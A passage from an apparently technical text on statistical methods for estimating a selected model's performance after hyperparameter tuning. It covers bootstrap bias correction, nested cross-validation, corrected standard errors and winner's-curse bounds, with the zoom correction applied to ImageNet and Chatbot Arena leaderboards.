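These effects make a BBC bound cautious in most cases, but they do not guarantee any particular coverage. The extra width is a by-product of the resampling and depends on how close the candidates are. Other errors make the bound less cautious. The calculation above ignores the dependence between folds, so scores can vary more from one data set to the next than they do between resamples of a single matrix. The matrix also contains no predictions from the final model, so resampling cannot show whether that model is worse than the ones trained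 in cross-validation.

### Resampling whole folds

Paraschakis and colleagues propose a faster variant called BBC-F, which resamples folds instead of items. It first replaces the $N$ rows of the matrix with $F$ rows, one per fold, each containing every configuration's score on that fold. Like BBC, it then draws $F$ rows with replacement, finds the configuration with the best average, and averages that configuration's scores over the folds not drawn.

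BBC computes $C$ scores over $N$ rows in each resample, which takes on the order of $BCN$ operations in total. BBC-F computes the fold scores once, in order $CN$ operations, and then uses only $F$ rows per resample, for a total of order $BCF + CN$. With 1,000 resamples, 766 configurations, 500 items and ten folds, that is about 8 million operations instead of 383 million. In timing tests by Paraschakis and colleagues, BBC-F was 10 to 100 times faster. The speedup matters less in practice, because training the 7,660 models normally takes far longer than either version of the bootstrap.

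BBC-F has a statistical advantage for AUC because it computes the AUC within each fold and so never compares predictions from different models. It also keeps together all the items that one model predicted.

The disadvantage is that ten folds give only ten rows to draw from. A resample leaves out 3.5 folds on average, and however many resamples the developer draws, there are only 1,022 possible groups of left-out folds. The lower bound then depends heavily on one or two folds in which the winner did badly. With 50 items, each fold contains five, so accuracy within a fold can take only six values. AUC is undefined in a fold with only one class, so Paraschakis and colleagues used fewer than ten folds in their simulations when the rarer class had fewer than ten items.

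### Fixed lists and adaptive searches

BBC simulates a developer who lists all the configurations in advance, tries every one and picks the best. Grid search works this way, as does random search, which draws its settings regardless of earlier results. Many tuning programs instead search adaptively, using the scores so far to choose what to try next. Paraschakis and colleagues warn that BBC's approximation to bootstrapping the whole analysis is valid only for fixed lists. A developer can still run BBC after an adaptive search, but it is unclear whether that biases the result, or in which direction.

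Suppose a program tries X, Y and Z, finds that X scores best, and then tries 20 variants of X. In a resample where Y beats X, repeating the search would have produced variants of Y. The matrix has no columns for those, so BBC can only choose among Y, Z and the many versions of X. The rows left out of the resample also influenced the search, since every item contributed to the scores that led the program to X. Bootstrapping the whole search would solve both problems, but it would require retraining models for each resample.

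Tsamardinos and colleagues' second algorithm uses a mild form of adaptivity to save time. After each fold, it resamples the predictions collected so far and drops any configuration that does worse than the current best in more than 99% of resamples. With 500 items, this typically reduced the number of models two- to fivefold, and the selected model's performance fell by at most 1.4%. With 100 items or fewer, the loss reached 9% in the worst case, because the algorithm often dropped more than 95% of the configurations after the first fold or two, based on only a few predictions. The bias of the performance estimate also grew on average. They therefore advise against dropping any configurations until each has about 50 predictions.

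### The original experiments

Tsamardinos and colleagues first tested BBC on simulated prediction matrices with 20 to 1,000 items and 50 to 2,000 configurations. They drew the configurations' true accuracies from distributions with means between 0.6 and 0.9, and repeated each of the 196 settings 500 times. The winner's uncorrected score was up to 17 percentage points too high. BBC's estimate was slightly too low, and the error shrank quickly as the number of items grew. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each fold, was almost unbiased. With 20 items, BBC's estimates were lower than those of nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 points in the worst case.

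For the real data, they used nine data sets from machine learning competitions, with between 600 and 7,000 items each. They reserved 70% of each data set for measuring true performance and drew samples from the other 30%, 20 at each of six sizes from 20 to 500 items. One data set was too small for samples of 500, so there were 1,060 samples in total. They tuned 610 configurations by AUC on each sample, and trained more than 135 million models in the whole experiment. BBC's estimates were mostly a little too low, with exceptions on two data sets at sizes between 40 and 100.

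They measured the coverage of BBC's two-sided intervals at eleven nominal levels from 50% to 99%:

| Items | Coverage of the BBC intervals |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above the nominal level; intervals wider than necessary |
| 100 | Closer to the nominal level, but still above it |
| 500 | No longer above it, because of failures on two data sets |

The failures with 500 items came from the data sets *madeline* and *jasmine*, where most of the true performances lay above the upper end of the interval. BBC's estimates were also furthest below the true performance on these two. A one-sided lower bound would still be correct in these cases, though lower than necessary. But a conservative estimate can make a two-sided interval miss the true performance once there are enough items to make the interval narrow.

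The experiment supports BBC's intervals less firmly than its size suggests. Each coverage figure combines 180 intervals (160 for samples of 500 items), so its standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points for 95% intervals even if the intervals were independent. They are not independent, because the 20 samples from each data set overlap. The pool for *jasmine* contained only 895 items, so two samples of 500 shared 279 items on average. Combining the data sets can also hide failures on one data set when the intervals on another are too wide, as the two exceptions illustrate.

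Repeating the cross-validation ten times with new random folds made the intervals much narrower and brought their coverage closer to the nominal level. With 40 or more items, it also led to equally good or better models. Three or four repeats were enough for most of the gain in the intervals. A draw that includes an item includes its predictions from every repeat, since these tend to be right or wrong together.

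### Estimating the bias from the folds

BBC grew out of an earlier correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation*, which also trains no new models. It treats each fold as a small data set of its own and asks how much better that fold's winner looks there than the overall winner does. Let $e_f(\theta)$ be the error of configuration $\theta$ in fold $f$, $\hat\theta$ the configuration with the lowest error overall, and $\hat\theta_f$ the one with the lowest error in fold $f$. The estimated bias is

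$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\Big[e_f(\hat\theta) - e_f(\hat\theta_f)\Big] ,$$

and the developer adds it to the winner's cross-validation error. The result is a point estimate, not an interval.

One example uses the activity of 4,718 genes to tell tumors from healthy tissue. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, and adding the estimated bias of 2.7 points gave a corrected error of 7.4%. The error on separate test samples was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

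The correction can also be far too large. In simulations with 40 items, 1,000 features and random labels, the true error was 50%. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation averaged 43.0%, and the correction raised it to 57.7%. With five folds, the corrected error was 52.4%. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that folds of only four items cause erratic results for very flexible classifiers.

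A simple calculation suggests a more systematic cause. A fold contains $1/F$ of the items, so a score within it has $\sqrt F$ times the standard error of a score on all the data, and the bias from picking the best is larger by the same factor. If the configurations are equally good, the formula estimates the difference between the bias in a fold and the bias on all the data, which is $\sqrt F - 1$ times the bias it should correct. That factor is 2.2 for ten folds and 1.2 for five. The nearest-neighbor results fit this prediction well, with corrections of 2.1 and 1.3 times the true bias. Other classifiers fit it less well. For one based on average gene profiles, the ten-fold correction was nearly exact, at 51.1%.

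Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every fold is a single item, is the extreme case. With many configurations, at least one will usually predict each item correctly. The lowest error in every fold is then zero, and the correction doubles the winner's error. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that an error of 70% would become 140%. In their simulations, the corrected estimates were too optimistic with 20 or 40 items and too pessimistic with 500 or more. They advise against using the correction.

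### Correcting the validation error

Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, solves the problem of scale and adds an interval. The method starts from a table of each model's error on each validation item and divides the items into folds, two by default. For each fold it takes the model with the lowest error there and checks how much worse that model does in the other folds. This measures the full selection bias for a data set the size of one fold. Dividing by $\sqrt F$ converts it to the bias for all the items:

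$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt F}\cdot\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\Big[\bar e_{-f}(\hat\theta_f) - e_f(\hat\theta_f)\Big] ,$$

where $\bar e_{-f}$ is the average error in the folds other than $f$. The corrected estimate is the winner's validation error plus $\hat\Delta$.

Guan proves that the remaining bias shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of validation items, and so becomes negligible next to the standard error. The proof assumes a fixed number of models, each either almost exactly as good as the best or clearly worse. It does not cover models that trail the best by about one standard error, which is common in practice.

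A second version, which does not need that assumption, adds random noise to the scores. Let $\hat e_j$ be model $j$'s validation error and $z_j$ simulated noise with the same variances and correlations as the sampling error in the $\hat e_j$. Apart from a small extra noise term, the developer selects the model with the lowest value of

$$\hat e_j + \sqrt{\alpha}\, z_j \qquad\text{and estimates its error by}\qquad \hat e_j - \frac{z_j}{\sqrt{\alpha}} ,$$

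with $\alpha = 0.1$. The noise enters the two expressions with opposite signs, and its size is such that they are uncorrelated. Under the normal approximation they are then independent, so the second works like a score on fresh data. It is very noisy, and Guan therefore averages the estimate over 100 draws of the noise. This also means that the estimate refers to an average over the models that might win.

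To build the interval, Guan recomputes the corrected estimate in 1,000 bootstrap samples and measures how much it differs from the average validation error of the models selected in those samples. Unlike BBC's percentiles, this describes how much the developer's reported number varies. The method then extends each end of the interval by $1/(\sqrt n \log n)$, or 2.2 percentage points for 100 items, to allow for any remaining bias.

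The simulations used a nominal level of 90% and 100 items. In the main ones, the candidates were lasso classifiers with different amounts of shrinkage, compared by five-fold cross-validation, and each setting had 1,000 runs:

| Setting | True error | Uncorrected | Corrected (folds) | Corrected (noise) | Coverage (folds) | Coverage (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, 10 features | 50.0% | 45.6% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 90% | 90% |
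| Random labels, 2,000 features | 50.0% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 49.4% | 89% | 87% |
| Real signal, 10 features | 9.0% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 8.6% | 95% | 96% |
| Real signal, 2,000 features | 40.8% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 40.2% | 89% | 87% |
| Correlated features, 10 | 7.7% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 95% | 97% |
| Correlated features, 2,000 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 91% | 93% |

The true errors are for ordinary selection. Selecting with noise changed them by at most 0.4 points, so the noise did not noticeably harm the choice of model. Both versions removed most of the bias. A separate simulation used 30 models whose true errors differed by about one standard error, which is the case that the proof for the first version leaves out. Coverage there was 91% for the fold version and 93% for the noise version.

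In two settings, the noise version's coverage was 87%, about three standard errors below the nominal 90%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. It occurred despite the added margin, and both settings have 2,000 features and only 100 items.

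## Cross-validating the whole selection procedure

BBC saves time by repeating the selection without retraining any models. A developer who has the compute to train more models can correct for selection by treating the search for the best configuration as part of the learning algorithm, and cross-validating the search and the training together. This is the older meaning of "nested cross-validation". Bates and colleagues gave the same name to a method that estimates how much a cross-validation score varies for a procedure fixed in advance. Their method addresses another cause of poor coverage, which affects even a single candidate, and does not correct for selection.

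### Selecting again in every fold

With 100 items and ten folds, the older method works as follows:

1. Set one fold of 10 items aside.
2. Run the whole selection on the other 90 items. Cross-validate every configuration on these nine folds, pick the best, and train it on all 90 items.
3. Score the resulting model on the 10 items set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds and average the ten scores.
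5. Run the selection once more on all 100 items to get the model to deploy.

Tsamardinos and colleagues report having used this method since 2005, and Varma and Simon proposed it around the same time. The early work came from bioinformatics, where data sets are often small.

Each round is a small fresh-data test, because the items in a fold play no part in choosing or training the model that they score. Let $S_f$ be the score on fold $f$, $D_{-f}$ the data outside that fold, and $\theta_{D_{-f}}$ the true performance of the model selected and trained on $D_{-f}$. With $n$ items and $F$ folds,

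$$\mathbb{E}[S_f \mid D_{-f}] = \theta_{D_{-f}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} S_f\right] = \theta_{(n-n/F)} ,$$

where $\theta_{(m)}$ is the average performance of the whole procedure, selection included, on $m$ items. The only bias left comes from the slightly smaller data sets. In the ten-model example, where all models have a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate averages exactly 80%. With one model at 0.90 and nine at 0.80, choosing on 90 items instead of 100 makes the estimate about 0.3 points too low under the normal approximation. BBC's estimate was 2.4 points too low in the same case.

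The ten rounds may select different configurations, and the developer deploys none of the ten models. The average also comes without an interval. Applying the Wald formula to the 100 held-out scores would give one, but the formula assumes that the scores are independent.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training folds. If the data contain a misleading pattern, all ten models are likely to learn it, and their errors rise together. Each item also influences the other folds' scores, because it helps train the models tested on those folds.

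Bates and colleagues describe this dependence with three numbers. Let $a_1$ be the variance of one item's error, $a_2$ the covariance between the errors of two items in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance for two items in different folds. The average error $\bar e$ then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n}\left[a_1 + \left(\frac{n}{F}-1\right)a_2 + \left(n-\frac{n}{F}\right)a_3\right] .$$

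The usual formula keeps only $a_1/n$. Since $a_2$ and $a_3$ are typically positive, it makes the standard error too small.

Their main illustration is a simulation with 90 items and 1,000 features, only four of which affect the label. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty at a fixed level, so there was nothing to select. Over 1,000 data sets, nominal 90% intervals missed the trained model's true error 31% of the time. The true variance was 2.65 times the estimated one, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. That factor explains the whole shortfall, because a normal 90% interval that is too narrow by this much misses 31% of the time. A one-sided 95% bound computed from the same variance estimate would cover about 84% of the time.

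Even very weak dependence between individual items can have an effect this large, because with 90 items, each error can be correlated with 89 others. An average correlation of about 0.02 is enough to produce the factor of 2.65.

More data reduces the problem. In an ordinary linear regression with 20 features, the usual intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 items. But a developer can't simply estimate the missing covariances from the scores. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of the variance of its result.

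### The corrected standard error

Bates and colleagues therefore run cross-validation many times on parts of the data, and check each result against a fold that it did not use:

1. Divide the items into $F$ folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate the fixed procedure on the other $F-1$ folds. Call the average error $\bar e_{\text{in}}$.
3. Train one model on all of those $F-1$ folds, and call its average error on the fold set aside $\bar e_{\text{out}}$.
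4. Record the squared gap $a = (\bar e_{\text{in}} - \bar e_{\text{out}})^2$. Also record $b$, the variance of the individual errors in the fold set aside, divided by the number of items in it.
5. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions into folds (200 in their experiments), and average the $a$ values and the $b$ values.

The squared gap is too large to serve as the error of cross-validation, because $\bar e_{\text{out}}$ comes from a small fold and is itself noisy. If $e^*$ is the true error of the model trained in step 3, then

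$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{in}} - e^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{in}} - \bar e_{\text{out}})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{out}} - e^*)^2\big] .$$

The averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ estimate the two terms on the right. The corrected standard error is

$$\widehat{\text{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{F-1}{F}\,\big(\bar a - \bar b\big)} ,$$

where the factor $(F-1)/F$ adjusts for the fact that each inner cross-validation had one fold fewer. In a made-up example with 100 items, ten folds and an error rate of 30%, $\bar b$ is about $0.21/10 = 0.021$. If the squared gaps average 0.026, the corrected standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.005}$, or 6.7 percentage points. The usual formula gives 4.6.

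The result is a small difference between two noisy averages, so it can be implausibly small, or even negative with few repetitions. The method therefore keeps it between the usual standard error and $\sqrt F$ times that value. The interval extends $z$ corrected standard errors to either side of the average inner error, after a further adjustment for the smaller training sets.

These are some of their results for nominal 90% intervals, which should miss 10% of the time:

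| Data and procedure | Usual interval misses | Corrected interval misses | Relative width of the corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 20 features, logistic regression | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 90 items, 1,000 features, lasso logistic regression | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 90 items, 1,000 correlated features, lasso logistic regression | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| 100 items, 500 features, lasso regression | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
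| 50 US communities, 99 features, crime rate | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| 50 fields, 174 features, type of crop | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The correction removes most of the excess misses, though it falls somewhat short in half of these settings. The evidence comes from simulations and resampled real data, all using linear or logistic models. Bates and colleagues prove that $\bar a - \bar b$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared error of cross-validation on the reduced data, but they do not prove that the interval reaches its nominal level. They calibrate the interval for the performance of the trained model, although they show that in linear regression cross-validation is better at estimating the average performance of the procedure.

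### Selection and dependence are separate problems

The two methods both put one cross-validation inside another, but use the inner one for different purposes:

| | Older nested cross-validation | Method of Bates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the inner cross-validation | Chooses a configuration | Produces an error estimate to check |
| Use of the outer fold | Scores the chosen model | Shows how far off the inner estimate was |
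| Result | An estimate free of selection bias | A standard error that allows for dependence |
| Remaining problem | Dependence between folds | Selection bias, if there was a selection |

If a developer picks the winner first and then applies the corrected standard error to its score, the interval is still centered on an inflated score. In the ten-model example, the models are fixed rather than retrained for each fold, so there is hardly any dependence between folds to correct. The corrected standard error is therefore about the same as the usual one, and a one-sided bound still covers the chosen model's true performance only about 60% of the time.

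Bates and colleagues avoided this situation in their lasso examples. In the regressions, for instance, they chose the penalty once on a separate data set and kept it for all repetitions. They expect their method to be useful for choosing settings too, but do not pursue that.

In principle, a developer can combine the two methods. The fixed procedure in Bates and colleagues' steps can be any program that takes data and returns a model, including one that tries 50 configurations and keeps the best. Each training step then repeats the whole selection, so the inner error has no selection bias and the standard error accounts for dependence. Rink questions how well either nested cross-validation or BBC reflects the trained model's performance.

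### The 2024 benchmark

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran the largest comparison of intervals for the error of a learning procedure. They tested 13 methods, including a single split, the usual cross-validation interval, the method of Bates and colleagues, and five kinds of bootstrap. The data came from 19 distributions, one from a large physics data set and 18 simulated, several of them modelled on real data. For most combinations they drew 500 data sets at each size, from 100 items up to 10,000 for the methods that needed less computation. The main experiment alone took more than 135 years of processor time.

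The first stage of the benchmark covers one procedure at a time, without any selection. The algorithms were linear and logistic regression, ridge-penalized versions of both, decision trees and random forests. The trees and forests had default settings, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty once in advance for each distribution and sample size.

They dropped methods whose coverage was on average more than 10 points too low, or whose intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. Five of the remaining methods went on to closer study:

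| Method | Fits at the suggested or usual settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single split, 90% for training | 1 | Coverage about 4 points too low on average; wide intervals |
| Usual cross-validation interval | 5 or 10 | Narrow intervals; coverage somewhat too low, and worse for decision trees |
| Corrected resampled-t | 25 | Coverage close to 95%; recommended for more than 100 items |
| Conservative-Z | 510 for small data, 105 for larger | Coverage close to 95%; somewhat wider intervals |
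| Bates and colleagues | 625 | Accurate with 100 or 500 items; slightly wide intervals; recommended for up to 100 items |

Nadeau and Bengio proposed corrected resampled-t and conservative-Z in 2003. Corrected resampled-t splits the data at random 25 times, each time training on 90% and scoring the model on the rest. If the 25 scores were independent, the variance of their average would be the variance of the scores times $1/25$. The method multiplies by $1/25 + 1/9$ instead, where $1/9$ is the ratio of test items to training items. This makes the standard error 1.9 times as large and keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width as the developer adds splits. The correction is a rule of thumb, with no proof that the interval has correct coverage.

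Conservative-Z divides the data into two random halves, computes the same kind of average in each, and repeats this for several divisions. The two halves in each division share no items, so the difference between their averages reflects the full variability, including the dependence between splits within each half. The method tends to overstate the standard error because scores vary more on half the data.

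A developer could get worse results than these averages. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left three distributions out of the main analysis because every method did very poorly on them, at least with the standard measures of error. The most extreme cases had outliers, heavy tails or highly correlated features. Coverage on these distributions improved considerably with an error measure that limits the effect of outliers.

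The benchmark's second stage comes closer to the problem of selection, because it applied the three best methods to tuned models. These were boosted trees and a neural network, each tuned by 50 steps of an adaptive search, and a lasso on data with up to 6,400 features. All three methods did well with the lasso. The method of Bates and colleagues did notably worse with the boosted trees and especially the neural network. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran it with only three repetitions to save time, and for the neural network nearly every standard error hit one of the limits set for implausible values. The poor result may therefore come from too few repetitions rather than from the tuning. They did not test more repetitions, and they call their analysis of tuning very limited. The benchmark doesn't show how well these intervals work for the best of several hundred configurations.

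### Later evidence on dependence

More recent results for the usual interval are worse. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the coverage of nominal 95% cross-validation intervals on 1,833 benchmark data sets, using logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Coverage averaged 55% with the normal multiplier and 70% with the larger multiplier from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of folds. It estimates that dependence makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. That alone would reduce coverage only to about 75%, so other errors must also contribute.

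The same study compared six kinds of interval on 1,761 data sets. Conservative-Z did best, as its results in the 2024 benchmark suggested, but even its coverage was below 95%. Some of the disagreement with the benchmark may arise because ordinary data sets leave less data in reserve for estimating the true performance, and errors in that estimate can look like failures of the interval.

Comparing two procedures can be harder than assessing one. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) considers the difference in error between two regressions that shrink their coefficients and set small ones to zero. In its simulations, the usual interval for this difference contained the true value too rarely. An alternative interval contained it more often than necessary but was several orders of magnitude wider. The usual interval probably fails because similar procedures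 make similar errors, which largely cancel in the difference, so variation due to the training data matters relatively more. Developers who use such an interval to decide whether the winner is better than the runner-up should be cautious, even if the interval works for each procedure alone.

### What it costs

With $C$ configurations and $F$ folds, Tsamardinos and colleagues count

$$F^2C + F + 1$$

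model fits for the older method, including the final model. For 766 configurations and ten folds that is 76,611 fits, compared with 7,661 for the selection alone. If each fit takes one second on one processor, the selection takes about two hours and the nested version 21 hours.

The method of Bates and colleagues takes about $RF^2$ fits for $R$ repetitions and $F$ folds, or 5,000 extra fits per interval with 200 repetitions and five folds. This is practical for small data sets and simple models. Bates and colleagues needed about ten seconds on a personal computer for their example with 90 items, even with ten folds. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that coverage and average width were stable with far fewer repetitions, although with fewer than 25 the width varied a lot from one data set to the next. With 25 repetitions and five folds, the number of fits falls to 625.

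Combining the two methods multiplies the number of fits. If each of the 625 fits is a complete selection among 766 configurations, the total is about 4.8 million fits, which would take 55 days at one second each. With 20 configurations and five-fold selection, the total is about 63,000 fits, which would take ten minutes at a hundredth of a second each. The corrected resampled-t method needs only 25 complete selections, or about 2,500 fits in the smaller case.

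The combined approach is therefore practical mainly for short lists of models that train quickly. Such lists are common when there are only 50 or 100 items. For a neural network that takes an hour to train, even the older method with ten configurations and five folds needs 256 fits, or almost 11 days on one machine. A developer with enough data to train such a network can often set aside a test set instead, which requires no extra fits.

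## Correcting for the fact of having won

The Šidák correction lowers the winner's bound by the same amount whether the winner beat the runner-up by one item or by twenty. But a narrow win is much more likely to be luck than a wide one, so some statisticians make the correction depend on the winner's lead. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) developed this approach for economists who pick the best of several treatments or policies. It works the same way for models if their scores are roughly normally distributed.

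### A bound based on the lead

Suppose that the $K$ scores are independent and normal, with the same known standard error $s$. Candidate $W$ wins, and the runner-up has the score $\hat p_R$. The winner's score must then be above $\hat p_R$, and because the scores are independent, the other candidates' scores reveal nothing else about it. Given the win, it therefore follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the usual bell curve around $p_W$ without the part below $\hat p_R$. If the winner's true accuracy were $p_0$, it would reach its observed score or a higher one with probability

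$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((\hat p_W-p_0)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\hat p_R-p_0)/s\big)} ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The conditional lower bound is the $p_0$ for which this probability is 5%.

In the ten-model example, the winner gets 86 of 100 items right and $s$ is about 0.035. If the runner-up gets 84 right, the conditional bound is 67.6%, far below the Šidák bound of 77.1%. The table shows how the conditional bound changes with the runner-up's score and includes the hybrid method, a compromise described below.

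| Runner-up's score | Conditional bound | Hybrid bound | Šidák bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 49.8% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| 84% | 67.6% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| 82% | 76.2% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| 80% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| 76% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 77.1% |

When the runner-up is far behind, the conditional bound returns to the naive 80.3%. It is higher than the Šidák bound once the lead exceeds 1.3 standard errors, or 4.5 points here. Among ten equally good, independent models, the winner leads by that much only about 8% of the time. The average lead is about half a standard error, so a runner-up at 84% is typical.

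### Why close contests give low bounds

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, explains the conditional bound with a rule. To test whether the winner's accuracy exceeds some value, one computes an ordinary one-sided p-value for every candidate. The Šidák correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.5%, while the conditional method requires it to be less than 5% of the second smallest.

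In a test of whether the winner is more than 75% accurate, the model with 86 correct answers has a p-value of 0.08%, which easily passes the Šidák test. The runner-up's p-value is 0.47%. The ratio of the two p-values is 16%, so the winner fails the conditional test, even though both scores are far above 75%. The conditional method takes it as given that the winner scored above 84%, because it could not have won otherwise, so the only evidence left is the 2-point lead.

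A small lead is weak evidence against even a very low accuracy. Far out in its tail, the normal distribution falls off almost exponentially. If the runner-up's score is $a$ standard errors above $p_0$, a score that passes it will exceed it by another $g$ standard errors with probability of about $e^{-ag}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$a \approx \frac{\ln 20}{g} \approx \frac{3}{g} ,$$

so halving the lead roughly doubles the distance from the score to the bound. As *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* notes, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that two-sided intervals of this kind have infinite expected length. If two models tie for first, there is no lower bound at all. With ten independent models and 100 items, that happens about 19% of the time.

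### Coverage given the winner

In return for these low bounds, the conditional method offers a stronger guarantee than simultaneous bounds do. It covers 95% of the time even if we count only the repetitions in which a particular candidate $k$ wins:

$$P(L_W \le p_W \mid W = k) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every } k .$$

This guarantee implies ordinary coverage, but the reverse does not hold. In the case with one model at 0.90 and nine at 0.80, the Šidák bound covers about 96% of the time overall under the normal approximation. It covers 99% of the time when the best model wins, but only 79% of the time when a weaker one does.

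Whether an interval needs coverage conditional on which candidate won depends on the question. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial. Someone who asks how well drug A works because drug A won needs coverage conditional on that win. Ordinary coverage may be enough for someone who wants to know about the winning treatment, whichever it is. It may also be enough for a developer who deploys the winner of every contest and cares about the overall error rate. A user who relies on one particular winning model is closer to the person asking about drug A.

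A fresh test set gives the same guarantee, and its bound does not become very loose when the top candidates' scores are close. But Andrews and colleagues show that ordinary sample splitting uses data inefficiently, and they construct better intervals for the same selected model.

### The hybrid method

Andrews and colleagues combine conditional and simultaneous bounds in a hybrid method. It assigns a small part $\beta$ of the error allowance $\alpha$ to simultaneous bounds and the rest to a conditional correction.

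With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 0.5\%$, the one-sided version works like this in the ten-model example. First compute simultaneous bounds at the 99.5% level, which lie 3.29 standard errors below the scores. The winner's is 74.6%. Now suppose that these bounds are all correct. The winner's score is then at most 3.29 standard errors above its true accuracy, so its distribution has a cutoff at the top as well as at the runner-up's score. Inverting this doubly truncated distribution gives the final bound, with an error rate of $(\alpha-\beta)/(1-\beta)$, or 4.5%. The simultaneous bounds hold with probability of at least $1-\beta$, so the total coverage is at least

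$$(1-\beta)\left(1-\frac{\alpha-\beta}{1-\beta}\right) = 1-\alpha .$$

The hybrid bound never falls below the 99.5% simultaneous bound, which solves the problem of near-ties. With the runner-up at 84%, the hybrid bound is 74.9%, 7 points above the conditional bound. With a distant runner-up it is 80.1%, so reserving the 0.5% lowers the bound by only 0.2 points.

The price is coverage given the winner. Because the simultaneous bounds do not have it, the hybrid method guarantees only ordinary coverage.

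The hybrid bound is never the highest in any row of the table, but it is always close to the highest, whereas each of the other two does poorly in some contests. In simulations modelled on two economic applications, Andrews and colleagues found that hybrid intervals were typically shorter than both conditional and simultaneous ones, often by a large margin.

Sood compares the hybrid method with a cruder one that computes a simultaneous bound at level $\beta$ and a conditional bound at level $\alpha-\beta$, and reports the higher of the two. The hybrid method is always better, but Sood argues that it can't be much better. In the ten-model example, when the runner-up is at 84%, the cruder method gives a bound of 74.6%, 0.3 points lower than the hybrid method's.

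### Spending the error allowance on contenders

In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian keep the simultaneous approach but avoid widening the interval to account for candidates that had no real chance of winning. Their method, the zoom correction, checks for every possible list of true accuracies whether the observed scores would be surprising if that list were correct.

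For each possible list of the candidates' true accuracies, the method sets a range around every accuracy so that all the scores fall within their ranges at least 95% of the time. A candidate far below the best gets a wide range, at least half its distance from the best. Its score will hardly ever fall outside that range, so it uses almost none of the 5% allowance for error. This leaves more of the allowance for the candidates near the top, so their ranges can be narrower. The method keeps every list whose ranges contain all the observed scores, and the winner's interval runs from its lowest to its highest accuracy on those lists.

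There is a shortcut that makes no assumption about how the scores depend on one another. Let $S(r)$ be a bound on the chance that a score misses its true value by more than $r$, and let $g_j$ be the winner's lead over candidate $j$, with $g_W = 0$. The lower end of the interval lies a distance $r$ below the winning score, where $r$ solves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} S\left(\max\left\{r,\ \frac{g_j-r}{3}\right\}\right) = \alpha .$$

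If every candidate is close to the winner, each term is $S(r)$ and the result is the Bonferroni correction. A candidate far behind contributes almost nothing, so if all the others are far behind, only the winner's term remains and the interval is the naive one. The hybrid method's interval never quite reduces to the naive one, because the method always reserves $\beta$.

However, the lower end of the zoom interval differs from Bonferroni's only if some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni distance. For a two-sided 95% interval in the ten-model example, that distance is 9.7 points, so a model would have to trail by 39 points, with a score below 47%. On small test sets, the zoom correction will therefore usually be no better than Bonferroni.

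With 10,000 items, a lead of 3.9 points is enough. Suppose the winner scores 86%, one rival scores 85.5% and the other eight score 75%. The lower end of the interval is then 0.78 points below the winning score, compared with 0.97 for Bonferroni and 0.68 for the naive interval.

This makes the method well suited to large public leaderboards, and Zrnic and Fithian apply it to two. The first ranks the TorchVision library's image classifiers on the ImageNet data set, both by how often the right label is a model's top prediction and by how often it is among the top five. The second is Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. Zrnic and Fithian used the models' win rates and their Bradley-Terry scores, which account for the strength of the opponents. On all four measures, the zoom correction gave a considerably shorter 90% interval for the leader than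 Bonferroni did.

They also listed the models that might really be the best, given the same 90% confidence:

| Leaderboard and measure | Possible best models, zoom | Possible best models, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first guess | 3 | 3 |
| ImageNet, first five guesses | 3 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, win rate | 6 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, Bradley-Terry | 1 | 2 |

The six models selected by win rate include an early version of GPT-3.5, which is on neither Bradley-Terry list. It may have faced weaker opponents.

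### Adding noise to the selection

Conditional bounds become too loose to be useful because conditioning on the win imposes a sharp cutoff, with the winner's score unable to fall below the runner-up's. If the selection is partly random, a model with a slightly lower score could still have won, so the cutoff becomes gradual. Guan's method averages over many noisy selections, but a developer can also add noise once and deploy whichever model wins.

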